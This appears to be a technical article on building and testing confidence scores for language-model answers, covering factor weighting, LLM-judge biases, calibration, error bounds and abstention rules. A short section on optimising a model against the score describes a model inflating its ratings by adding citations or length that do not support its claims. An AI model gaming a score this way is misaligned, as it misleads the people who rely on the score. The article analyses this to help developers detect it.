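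Overlapping factors distort the weights further. If raters give nearly the same rating for clarity and structure, both measure something like polish, which then has a total weight of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for evidence. If the developer merges the two into one factor with a weight of 0.3 and rescales the weights to add up to 1, evidence has a weight of 0.57 and polish 0.43. The polished answer then scores 0.58 and the rough one 0.73. The same problem arises when a composite includes agreement rate, semantic entropy and average similarity as separate factors, because all three depend largely on how much the samples differ.

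### How the choice of scale changes the result

A rating of 1 on a five-point scale becomes 0.2 if the developer divides by 5, but 0 if the developer subtracts 1 and divides by 4. If the composite score is a geometric mean, that 0 makes the whole score 0.

Another common method rescales each factor so that the worst answer in the batch gets 0 and the best gets 1. If the evidence ratings in a batch run from 0.30 to 0.90, while clarity and structure already run from 0 to 1, the polished answer scores 0.57 after rescaling and the rough one 0.70, which reverses their original order. Adding one very bad answer to the batch could change the other answers' scores again.

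Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2026), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, use this kind of relative scale in their Composite Reliability Score (CRS), which rates whole models. It has three parts:

C = max(0, 1 − ECE / largest ECE among the models compared)

R = 1 − average drop in accuracy / average accuracy on the original questions

U = (AUROC − 0.5) / 0.5

CRS = (C + R + U) / 3

In the CRS, C measures calibration, R measures robustness to typos, paraphrases and misleading word substitutions, and U measures how well the model's uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones. Salla and colleagues consider a model with a CRS of at least 0.8 suitable for use with minimal supervision, one between 0.6 and 0.8 suitable with human oversight, and anything lower unsuitable for safety-critical settings. The score does not include accuracy, so a model that is right only 30% of the time could in principle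 score 1.

Among the ten open models that Salla and colleagues tested on question answering, Falcon-7B had the largest ECE, 0.062. Its C is therefore 0, even though its confidence and accuracy differed by only about six percentage points on average. Adding an eleventh model with an ECE of 0.124 would raise Falcon's C to 0.5 and its CRS by 0.17, with no change in Falcon itself. The researchers acknowledge that the method can exaggerate small gaps.

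Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Mistral-8x22B is the only model in the top band, with a CRS of 0.81. Its reported ECE is 0.031, half of Falcon's, so the formula gives a C of 0.50, but the results list 0.91. With a C of 0.50, its CRS would be 0.67. The listed totals for the three lowest-scoring models also differ from the averages of their listed parts. Falcon's parts, for example, average 0.31, but its listed total is 0.52. Even with the parts as listed, Mistral-8x22B falls to 0.79 when robustness gets half the weight, as in one of the paper's sensitivity tests, and the top band is then empty.

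Some composite scores are deliberately nonlinear. Scale, a company that sells AI data and evaluation tools, combines accuracy, retrieval, quality (grammar and coherence) and safety into what it calls a confidence score for an application. A curve pushes low category scores down and high ones up, and the total depends on the distance from an application with 100 in every category. An application with 80 in every category gets 87. One with 10 in a single category and 100 in the others gets 52, so a weak category lowers the score much more than it would in a plain average, which would be 77.5. The score is 52 whether the weak category is accuracy or quality.

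### What two decimal places can hide

A score such as 0.69 is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. If each rating in the two-answer example has an independent error of about 0.1, the weighted average has an error of about 0.06. The difference of 0.03 between the two answers is therefore too small to mean much, and changing one clarity rating by 0.1 is enough to remove it.

An output's score can also depend on which model judges it. Ahuja had four language models rate the same outputs, and GPT-5.5 gave totals averaging 0.7 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.6's. He therefore advises comparing scores only when they come from the same judge. That advice is hard to reconcile with a fixed pass mark of 4.0, since an output that gets 4.5 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 could get 3.8 from GPT-5.5.

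The way a composite score handles missing signals can change its label from low to high. In *Visible Reasoning*, Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues (2026) score how strongly each source seems to have influenced an AI agent's answer, not whether the answer is right. They combine four signals with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and call a score high from 0.70 and low below 0.40. In one demonstration, a student's social-media profile scored 0.68 for similarity to the final answer and 1 for directness. The other two signals compare a source with the model's reasoning steps, which weren't available for this source. Counting the missing signals as zero would give 0.4 × 0.68 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37, which is low. Anbalagan and colleagues instead divided the unused weight between the two available signals in proportion to their original weights, which gives 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.74, which is high. This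 choice is sound, because counting missing signals as zero would cap such sources at 0.5. But a reader who sees only "high" can't tell that the score uses two signals instead of four, so their interface indicates when the weights have changed.

### Fitting the weights to graded answers

A developer with an answer key can choose weights by how well they work. UQLM, the software toolkit that Bouchard and Chauhan released with their paper, takes a weighted average of confidence scores. These can include agreement between samples, token probabilities and a language model's verdict on the answer. The developer tunes it as follows:

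1. Collect answers from the model and grade each one as right or wrong.
2. Compute every component score for every answer.
3. Search for the weights that give the highest AUROC.
4. Keep those weights and find the threshold that gives the highest F1.

F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted answers that are right and the share of right answers that the rule accepts. The developer can also search for the weights and threshold together.

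Tuning can give a redundant component little or no weight, and it can partly correct for components with mismatched scales. For instance, UQLM converts cosine similarity to a 0–1 scale by adding 1 and dividing by 2, so unrelated answers with a similarity of 0 get 0.5, while an exact-match score for the same answers would be 0.

Bouchard and Chauhan tested the method on 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, using the older models GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They tuned it on four-fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest, rotating until every question had been tested. For Gemini, the tuned average's F1 was higher than the best single score's on one dataset, equal on two, and 0.01 to 0.04 lower on three. They conclude that it typically beats its components, which is fair for most components but not for the best one. On every dataset, the best single score was one of two that compare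 samples with an entailment classifier. A developer who used one of those alone might have done about as well.

If every component of a composite score measures agreement, adjusting the weights can't expose a wrong answer that the model repeats every time, because each component equals 1 and so does any weighted average of them.

### The case for crude weights

Composite scores are much more transparent than a single overall verdict from a person or a model, because anyone can see the factors, recalculate the total and argue about a weight.

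Older evidence also suggests that the weights need not be exact. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared people's predictions with weighted sums of the same information. Some sums used weights fitted to past cases, while others used equal weights or random weights with the right sign, so that a better test score, for example, always counted in a student's favour. The table gives correlations with the actual outcome for three of his examples.

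| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' first-year grades | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by university staff | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges in all three comparisons and better than fitted weights in two. Fitted weights were clearly better only for the psychiatric patients, with 861 cases and 11 test scores. When there are few cases, fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the data. Dawes suggests that fitting becomes worthwhile at 15 or 20 cases per factor, so a developer with 50 graded answers and seven factors may do better with equal weights.

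He explains the result by arguing that people choose and rate relevant factors well but combine them badly. In one study he cites, doctors rated features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then gave an overall severity rating. The overall rating did not predict how long the patients lived, but a weighted sum of the separate ratings did.

Small changes in weights also tend to have little effect on a ranking. If three factors are uncorrelated and vary equally, scores with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 have a correlation of 0.99 with equally weighted scores. Answers with close scores can still change places, as the two example answers do, but most of a long list stays in order. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) similarly found that changing how language-model judges' scores were weighted and combined brought no consistent improvement when the criteria and individual judgements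 were held fixed.

Dawes dealt mainly with comparative choices, such as which applicants to admit. When critics objected that a correlation doesn't account for the harm mistakes cause, he replied that most social decisions involve picking the best of several options, which requires a good ranking. A developer deciding whether to release an answer also needs to know the error rate at the chosen cut-off, because even the best answer in a batch may be wrong.

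His result also requires the factors to be on comparable scales before anyone adds them. If raw admission-test scores of 750 and 680 were added to grade averages of 3.3 and 3.7, for example, the grades would barely affect the totals. More importantly, each factor must predict the outcome in a known direction. If three uncorrelated factors each have a correlation of 0.3 with correctness, their equal-weighted average has a correlation of 0.52 with it. If the factors have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the average's correlation with correctness is only 0.32, so the second and third factors add almost nothing.

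Including a factor unrelated to correctness makes the composite worse at predicting it. Suppose evidence has a correlation of 0.5 with correctness, clarity and structure have none, and the three ratings vary equally and independently. Weighting them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 gives a composite whose correlation with correctness is only 0.34, so the developer would do better to use the evidence rating alone.

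## What evidence, clarity and structure factors measure

A rating is useful in a confidence score only if right answers tend to get higher ratings than wrong ones. Raters judge evidence by an answer's sources, clarity by its wording, and structure by its format and the order of its steps. Only the evidence rating requires them to compare the answer's claims with something outside the answer.

### Evidence: a link, a relevant page or a supporting passage

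Suppose an answer gives a medicine's maximum dose as 40 mg and cites the manufacturer's leaflet. The link works and the leaflet is about the right medicine, but it gives the maximum as 20 mg. A rater who checks only that the link works or that the page is relevant, without reading the passage, will miss the error and rate the evidence highly.

At the consultancy PwC, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured all three properties in *Cited but Not Verified*. Fourteen models searched the web and wrote reports with citations. A program then paired each sentence with its cited links and fetched the pages. A language model judged whether each page was relevant and whether it supported the sentence. The table shows the results for five of the models.

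| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

The first two checks, for a working link and a relevant page, are poor predictors of the third, whether the page supports the claim. For GPT-5.4, 52.3% of citations did not support their claims, but only 6.3% led to irrelevant pages. Even if all the irrelevant citations were among the unsupported ones, a relevance check would catch only 12% of the unsupported citations. Relevance would have an AUROC of at most 0.56 as a predictor of support, and a working link would have one of 0.5.

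Allowing models more tool calls, such as web searches, made their citations less likely to support their claims. The share of GPT-5.4's citations that did so fell from 78.6% with a limit of two calls to 16.7% with a limit of 150, and Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. At least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of cited pages were relevant throughout, so a rater who rewards a long list of relevant sources may favour the reports with the least reliable citations.

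The support figures may be too low. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program also attached it to the uncited sentences before it, even though it may have applied only to the last sentence. The judge also counted uncertain cases as unsupported. The share of questions with valid citations is a multiple of 1/30 for every model, which suggests that each model answered about 30 questions, although the paper describes a set of 130.

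Other studies differ widely on how often sources support AI answers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across public research tools, though their model judge's decisions had a correlation of only 0.62 with people's. They also found that tools often list sources that the answer never cites, which makes the answer look better supported than it is. For medical questions, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, found that even with web search, sources did not support about 30% of GPT-4o's statements, and nearly half of its responses were not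 fully supported. Because the rates depend so much on the tool, the task and the judge, a developer needs to measure support on answers from the intended use.

A supported claim can still be false if the source is wrong. A true claim can also be unsuitable for the user, as when a leaflet correctly states the adult dose but the patient is a child. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health information, distinguishes whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim from whether it is adequate for the user's situation. A correct answer can also get a low evidence rating, as when a model names Canberra as Australia's capital without citing a source.

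### Clarity: wording and trust

"The capital of Australia is Sydney" is as clear as "The capital of Australia is Canberra", so a rater who doesn't know the answer has no reason to rate them differently. Clarity is still plausibly linked to correctness, since a model that has no good answer may wander or contradict itself.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how explanations affect trust. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 multiple-choice or short trivia questions with a model's answers, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. With the models' default explanations, participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78.

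A second experiment varied explanation length. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People trusted long explanations more than short ones, with a Bayes factor of 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length affected trust as if it didn't. They also trusted short explanations more than none. But the AUROC of their estimates was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without any, so the extra text raised trust without helping people spot errors.

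Most participants weren't experts in the subjects, and specialists might have benefited more from the explanations. The experiment also tested length and expressed certainty rather than clarity as a whole. Still, someone rating clarity may well give a longer explanation a higher score, and in this experiment longer explanations made people more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones.

Wording can carry useful information if it reflects the model's actual uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues simulated showing people "I am not sure" when the model's token probabilities were low and "I am sure" when they were high. This improved the calibration and AUROC of people's estimates but did not make their own answers more accurate. The useful information came from the token probabilities, which a developer can include directly in a confidence score.

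Without that kind of adjustment, confident wording is a poor guide to accuracy. *Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness* (Xia, 2026) traced models' statements of confidence to the training data that influenced them. The analysis indicates that models may learn these statements from general phrases of certainty rather than from evidence about the question.

Leaving out complications can also make an answer easier to follow. Venkit and colleagues called an answer to a debate question one-sided if it didn't include statements both for and against. By that definition, 54.7% of GPT-5's deep research answers and 94.8% of Copilot's were one-sided.

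Language models that rate text also have trouble with length. The test data in *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) include 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, some of them deliberately written to be natural but factually wrong. Gemini 3 Flash, used as the judge, matched the reference labels for factual accuracy 87% of the time. It recognised 70% of the answers labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too long. This does not show that the judge preferred long answers, but Onweller and colleagues cite earlier work that did find a bias towards longer answers in model judges.

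### Structure: valid format and sound steps

A structure rating can measure whether an answer follows a required format. Software that reads answers automatically depends on that format, and a failure to follow it may show that the model ignored part of its instructions. An answer in the correct format can still contain wrong information.

*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) gives the example of a model extracting data from an invoice for $1,530.00 dated 12 February 2024. The output has all four required fields, but gives the date as 2024-02-31 and the amount as 1530.50. A stricter format check could reject the date, since 31 February doesn't exist, but it would miss the wrong amount because 1530.50 is a valid value for an invoice.

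Their method, CONSTRUCT, makes five calls to a language model that checks the output against the original document. Some calls rate the whole output, some rate every field, and others list suspicious fields before giving an overall rating. In the example, the vendor gets 0.99, the date 0.03, the amount 0.16 and the currency 0.98. The method combines field ratings from a single call using the harmonic mean:

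document score = n / Σᵢ (1 / Sᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is the rating of field i and n is the number of fields. If one call gave the four ratings above, their harmonic mean would be 0.10 and their ordinary average 0.54. The low result is appropriate if one wrong field makes the whole record unusable. These ratings concern the fields' content, so they belong with evidence rather than structure. Goh and Mueller report better error detection than existing methods on four datasets, but they work for Cleanlab, which makes the tool.

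Structure can also mean that an answer sets out its reasoning in orderly steps. Missing or contradictory steps may reveal a mistake, but tidy steps can contain false facts even when the final answer is right. *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models* (Ishii, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about whether Akira Kurosawa or Quentin Tarantino won an Academy Award first. A model correctly answered Kurosawa but dated his first award to 1980 instead of 1951. The mistake did not affect the answer because Tarantino's first award came later, in 1994. Earlier research cited in the paper found right answers with faulty reasoning in 31% of cases on a set of Japanese questions of this kind.

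To find right answers with faulty evidence, researchers asked models to write each supporting fact as a subject, relation and object. One version drew ten samples and measured confidence in a fact by the share of samples that contained it. Across the methods they tried, confidence in individual facts detected these answers with an AUROC of up to 0.84. A developer could use the same approach to find weak steps, though a false date that appears in every sample would still get full confidence.

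These cases also affect how developers test structure. If graders mark only the final answer, they count a well-organised chain of reasoning with a false step as a success when the answer is correct. This makes structure look more closely related to sound reasoning than it is.

### When a language model gives the ratings

A judge's impression of one factor can affect its rating of another, which psychologists call a halo effect. The polished answer from the previous section has ratings of 0.30 for evidence and 0.95 each for clarity and structure. If its good writing raises the evidence rating by 0.20, to 0.50, the composite score rises from 0.69 to 0.77. The answer then also passes a gate that requires an evidence rating of at least 0.50.

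Rating each factor in a separate call reduces the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this and cites research on halo effects in human raters going back to 1920. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of essay scoring, separate calls cut halo by half. The audit found no credible sign that models were worse than the more halo-prone human rater when both used the same scoring scheme, but it leaves the question open.

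Even when evidence is rated in a separate call, a fluent introduction can influence the rating if the judge still reads the whole answer. A developer can reduce this influence by showing the judge only one claim and the passage it cites. The developer can then also see which claim lacks support.

Judges can rank answers similarly but differ in how harshly they rate them. In the essay audit, every judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest judge wrongly failed many more essays at a fixed pass mark. Calibrating the judges against essays with known scores reduced the highest rate of wrongful failures from 56% to 10%. A new version of a model can also be harsher or more lenient than the old one. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five version changes in the audit, but detecting the smallest change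 took about 100 essays.

Judges also tend to be too sure of their verdicts. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on pairs of responses in which one was correct and the other subtly wrong. GPT-4o got 49.7% of the pairs right, and its stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.39. They then asked each model for ten verdicts on the same pair and used the agreement rate as its confidence. GPT-4o's calibration error rose to 0.47, while Mistral-Nemo's fell from 0.74 to 0.69, still very poor. The best judge, Qwen3-235B, got 77.4% of the pairs right, and its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.12.

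Repeated ratings do reveal random variation. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes rating each response ten times at temperature 0.7, and at least one rating in five differed from the most common one. Averaging reduces this variation but leaves any error common to all ten ratings. If a judge overrates fluent answers by b and its ratings also vary randomly with standard deviation s, the typical error of an average of k ratings is

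√(b² + s²/k)

If the ratings share a bias of b = 0.2 and each has independent random noise with standard deviation s = 0.1, the root-mean-square error is 0.22 for one rating and 0.20 for the average of ten. Ten ratings that agree may all be too high for the same reason, just as ten samples can contain the same wrong answer.

Changing the scoring prompt can expose some biases that repetition misses. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges' scores shifted when the prompt was changed, for example by replacing the numbers on the scale with Roman numerals, and that each judge favoured particular scores. More capable models tended to be less sensitive to such changes. This test won't reveal a bias that is the same under every prompt, such as a preference for fluent writing.

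### Optimising a model against the score

Developers can use a composite score to choose among answers or to train the model that writes them. Rao and Callison-Burch, for example, use ratings on separate criteria both to revise an AI agent's instructions and to provide rewards in reinforcement learning. Optimising for such a score tends to increase whatever raises it most easily, which may be clarity and structure rather than truth.

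Suppose a score weights evidence at 0.4, clarity at 0.3 and structure at 0.3, and the three ratings are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. If a developer generates many answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score, each factor's expected share of the improvement in the score is its squared weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Evidence accounts for 0.16/0.34, or 47%, and clarity and structure account for the other 53%. If clarity and structure are unrelated to correctness, more than half of the improvement in the score is also unrelated to correctness.

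Training can go further, because it changes the answers a model produces. If every answer comes to score 0.95 for both clarity and structure, those factors no longer distinguish between answers but still add 0.57 to each total. An answer then needs an evidence rating of only 0.33 to reach 0.70, the threshold for "high" confidence in the earlier example. Before training, an answer rated 0.6 for both clarity and structure needed 0.85 for evidence.

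The evidence rating is also open to this kind of optimisation. If the judge rewards the number of citations, the model can raise its rating by adding more, whether or not they support its claims. If the judge rarely marks answers as too long, the model can add text with little risk of a penalty. A score that predicted correctness before training may stop doing so afterwards, so a developer needs to grade new answers that were not used in training.

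### Reporting quality apart from confidence

Clarity and structure are still worth measuring. A correct answer that a reader misunderstands can do as much harm as a wrong one, and software may be unable to process an answer in the wrong format. Clear writing also helps a reader find the claim that needs checking.

A developer can report these ratings next to the confidence score instead of adding them to it. For the polished answer, the report would show clarity 0.95, structure 0.95 and evidence 0.30. The developer would then know that the answer needs better sources, while a composite score of 0.69 would make it look moderately good in every respect. If a right answer is in an invalid format, the developer can ask the model to reformat it without doubting its content.

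The main argument against keeping the ratings separate is that clarity or structure might predict correctness on a particular task. A model might write muddled explanations mainly when its answer is wrong, or leave out steps when its calculation fails. A developer can check this on graded answers before deciding.

### Testing a score by removing factors

The test compares how well the score predicts correctness with and without each factor:

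1. Collect answers from the intended use and have people grade them as right or wrong, without seeing the ratings.
2. Rate each answer for evidence, clarity and structure in separate calls.
3. Compute the composite score and its AUROC.
4. Remove one factor, rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1, and compute the AUROC again.
5. Put that factor back and repeat the process for the others.

The following six answers are invented, and the composite uses weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

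| Answer | Evidence | Clarity | Structure | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Right | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Right | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Wrong | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Wrong | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Wrong | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The full composite scores the right answer higher in seven of the nine pairs of one right and one wrong answer, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. Removing evidence lowers the AUROC to 0.22, while removing clarity raises it to 1.00 and removing structure raises it to 0.89. In this batch, evidence belongs in the confidence score, and the other two factors make it worse.

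Six answers are far too few for a real decision. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers and an AUROC of 0.75, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.07. Because the two versions of the score use the same answers, the difference between their AUROCs is usually more precise than either AUROC alone. The developer can estimate that precision by repeatedly resampling the batch's questions with replacement and checking how much the difference varies. If the weights were fitted to graded answers, the developer should refit them after each removal and measure the result on answers not used for fitting.

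Removing only one of two overlapping factors changes little, so the developer should also remove clarity and structure together. If the system already uses agreement among samples, the comparison should include the agreement rate, because a factor that predicts correctness on its own may not improve predictions once that rate is included. The same test can compare three ways of rating evidence: whether the links work, whether the sources are relevant, and whether they support the answer.

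A developer can test what affects the judge's evidence rating by editing an answer in two separate ways. Making the answer more fluent without changing its facts should not change the rating, while changing one fact without changing the style should lower it. If the more fluent version gets a higher evidence rating, the judge is partly rating the writing.

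## How a score is tested before it decides a release

A score may rank right answers above wrong ones and still let too many errors through. Before using it to decide which answers to release, a developer needs an estimate of the error rate among the accepted answers, and of how far off that estimate could be. The test is the same for an agreement rate, an entropy or a composite score:

1. Collect questions like those expected in use, in about the same proportions.
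2. Generate and score answers with the exact model, prompt and settings planned for release.
3. Have people grade the answers as right or wrong without seeing the scores.
4. Split the questions into a development part and a test part.
5. Use the development part to convert scores into probabilities and choose a threshold.
6. Apply the threshold to the test part once, and compare the error rate with a limit set beforehand.

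The best test questions usually come from real users, because the ones a team invents tend to be tidier. Lonkar recommends keeping related items in the same part of the split. If ten invoices from one supplier share a layout, putting five in each part makes the test too easy. He also recommends having two people label critical items independently, giving ambiguous items their own label, and counting failed or timed-out outputs in the results.

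### From a score to a probability

Isotonic regression is a common way to convert scores into probabilities. It replaces each score with the share of answers with that score that were right. If a higher score has a lower share than the score below it, the method merges the two scores, so the probability never falls as the score rises. The table shows an invented development set of 200 answers.

| Agreement rate | Answers | Right | Share right | Fitted probability |
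|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or less | 44 | 20 | 45% | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 13 | 65% | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 38 | 35 | 92% | 0.92 |
| 1.0 | 78 | 75 | 96% | 0.96 |

The share of correct answers is lower at 0.8 than at 0.7, so both scores get their combined share of 25 in 40. All 78 unanimous answers get 0.96, including the three wrong ones.

Franck, Vennos and colleagues (2025), in *Clustering Zero-Shot Uncertainty Estimations to Assess LLM Response Accuracy for Yes/No Q&A*, grouped a classifier's probabilities into clusters and measured accuracy across them. They then reused this mapping from clusters to accuracy on a small set of questions from US government websites. Reusing a mapping reduces the grading needed, but the developer still needs some graded answers from the new source to check that the mapping fits.

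Once the scores are probabilities, the developer can choose the threshold by cost. Let q be the probability that an answer is right, r the chance that it is still wrong after a person reviews it, c the cost of a review and L the loss from a wrong answer. Lonkar shows that review costs less on average when

q < 1 − r − c/L

If a review costs $6, a wrong answer costs $80 and 3% of reviewed answers are still wrong, the cut-off is 0.895. The developer should accept answers with an agreement rate of 0.9 or more. If a wrong answer costs $400 instead, the cut-off rises to 0.955 and only unanimous answers pass.

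### The result on held-out questions

Suppose the developer chooses 0.9 and applies it to a test part of 200 questions. Of these, 120 answers pass and 6 of them are wrong, so coverage is 60% and selective risk is 5%. Another 120 accepted answers might contain more errors. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the error rate U at which six or fewer errors would occur in only 5% of such tests:

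Σₖ₌₀⁶ C(120, k) Uᵏ (1 − U)¹²⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05

Here C(120, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from 120. The solution is U = 0.096, so the true error rate could plausibly be almost twice the observed rate. The rule passes with a limit of 10% but fails with a limit of 8%.

If none of the 120 accepted answers is wrong, the equation reduces to (1 − U)¹²⁰ = 0.05, and the bound is 2.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of answers gives nearly the same result. The table shows how many accepted answers, all correct, are needed to bring the bound down to a given limit.

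| Error limit | Accepted answers needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Any errors raise the number of accepted answers needed. If 5% are wrong, it takes about 1,600 accepted answers to bring the upper bound on the error rate down to 6%.

### Why one batch can't both choose and test a threshold

The 95% bound is valid for a threshold chosen without looking at the test results. Suppose a score is useless, so that 10% of answers are wrong at every threshold, and a developer wants a bound below 10%. A single threshold fixed in advance would pass by luck at most 5% of the time. If the developer tries ten thresholds and keeps whichever passes, the chance of a lucky pass could reach 40% with independent results. The results overlap, because a loose threshold accepts every answer that a strict one does, so the chance is lower but can still be well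 above 5%. Trying several scores, prompts or grouping rules on the same data causes the same problem.

Testing several thresholds on the same questions makes it more likely that one passes by chance. To avoid this, the developer can choose a threshold on the development part of the questions and test it once on the other part. If there are too few questions to split, the developer can divide the permitted 5% chance that the bound is too low by the number of thresholds, which is called a Bonferroni correction. With ten thresholds, each needs an upper bound at 99.5% confidence instead of 95%. For 6 errors in 120, this raises the upper bound on the error rate from 9.6% to 12.5%.

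Another option is to start with a strict threshold and loosen it in steps fixed in advance, stopping at the first threshold whose bound exceeds the limit. This procedure can accept an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one it tests passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. The starting threshold has to accept enough answers for the bound not to exceed the limit, which means at least 29 answers for a 10% limit.

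*COIN* (2025) describes a method that picks the loosest threshold whose error bound is within the limit. The method relies on the error rate rising steadily as the threshold loosens, but Lonkar points out that it may not. In Bahuguna's test of Llama-3-8B, answers with higher agreement were no more accurate than those with lower agreement.

### What conformal prediction and risk control guarantee

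Conformal prediction gives a range or set of answers that contains the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to quality ratings from a language model. In the simplest version, the developer takes n outputs that people have also rated and measures the gap between the model's rating and the human rating for each one. The developer then sorts the gaps from smallest to largest and picks the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted miss rate. The range extends by that gap on either side of a new rating. With 99 outputs and α = 0.1, the developer uses the 90th smallest gap. If that gap is 0.8 points, a new rating of 3.5 gets a range from 2.7 to 4.3.

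The range then contains the human rating with a probability of at least 90%. That probability is an average over all new cases and over the random choice of the 99 outputs, so it isn't guaranteed for each case or subgroup. For example, if four-fifths of cases are easy and the rest are hard, the average is 90% when the ranges contain the human rating for 97.5% of easy cases but only 60% of hard ones.

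The guarantee assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability distribution. Random draws from one stable source meet this assumption, but a new type of customer or a new model version usually violates it.

Sheng and colleagues tested nine conformal methods, each meant to give ranges that contain the human rating 90% of the time. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, one method, R2CCP, gave ranges averaging 0.7 points wide for the consistency of summaries and 2.6 points for their coherence, on a scale from 1 to 5. A 2.6-point range offers little help in deciding whether to release a summary. On four reasoning datasets of about 200 examples each, the ranges contained the human rating only 84% to 86% of the time before the researchers adjusted the ends to fit the rating scale. They suggest that there were too few examples.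 But the conformal guarantee also covers small samples, so an average shortfall over 30 random splits suggests that some step in the fitting didn't meet the guarantee's conditions.

Other methods produce a set of answers. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) cites one called ConU, which builds sets intended to contain a correct answer at a chosen rate. For a question about Australia's capital, the set might be Sydney and Canberra. If the developer builds the set only from sampled answers and every sampled answer is Sydney, the set can't include Canberra, the correct answer.

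Risk control limits the error rate among accepted answers. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) calculate an upper bound on this rate for each candidate threshold. Among the thresholds whose bound is below the limit, they choose the one that accepts the most answers. If the calibration and deployment data are exchangeable, the chosen threshold meets the limit with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, up to one calibration set in 20 may lead to a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit. The limit applies to accepted answers as a whole, so a rule with an error rate of 5% may still accept answers to one kind of question that the model usually gets wrong.

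Neither method can find a good threshold if none exists for that score. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports that entropy scores for Ministral 8B, a small open model, could not keep errors at or below 15% on biomedical questions without withholding nearly all answers. Adding a trained predictor of correctness generally brought error rates closer to their targets across three datasets.

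### A test of abstention and repair

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) tested a simple rule in *When Models Hesitate*, a paper from a student workshop at the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting. They gave 130 prompts to each of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for a total of 520 prompt-model pairs. The prompts were 50 school maths problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. For each pair, they drew five samples at temperature 0.7, took the most common answer and computed the entropy.

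All five samples agreed in 421 pairs, and 40 of those answers (9.5%) were wrong. In the other 99 pairs, 61 answers (61.6%) were wrong. Accepting only unanimous answers gave 81.0% coverage and raised accuracy from 80.6% to 90.5%.

Arana and colleagues conclude that the threshold needs little tuning because results were identical for every value from 0 to 0.5. They were identical because, with five samples, the lowest entropy above zero is 0.5004 (a 4–1 split), so every threshold up to 0.5 accepts only unanimous answers. A threshold of 0.6 also accepts 4–1 splits, and accuracy falls to 84.2%. Those figures imply that more than half of the 4–1 majority answers were wrong. The researchers do not report a separate test set, but this probably matters less than it would for a finer score because there are so few distinct thresholds to choose from.

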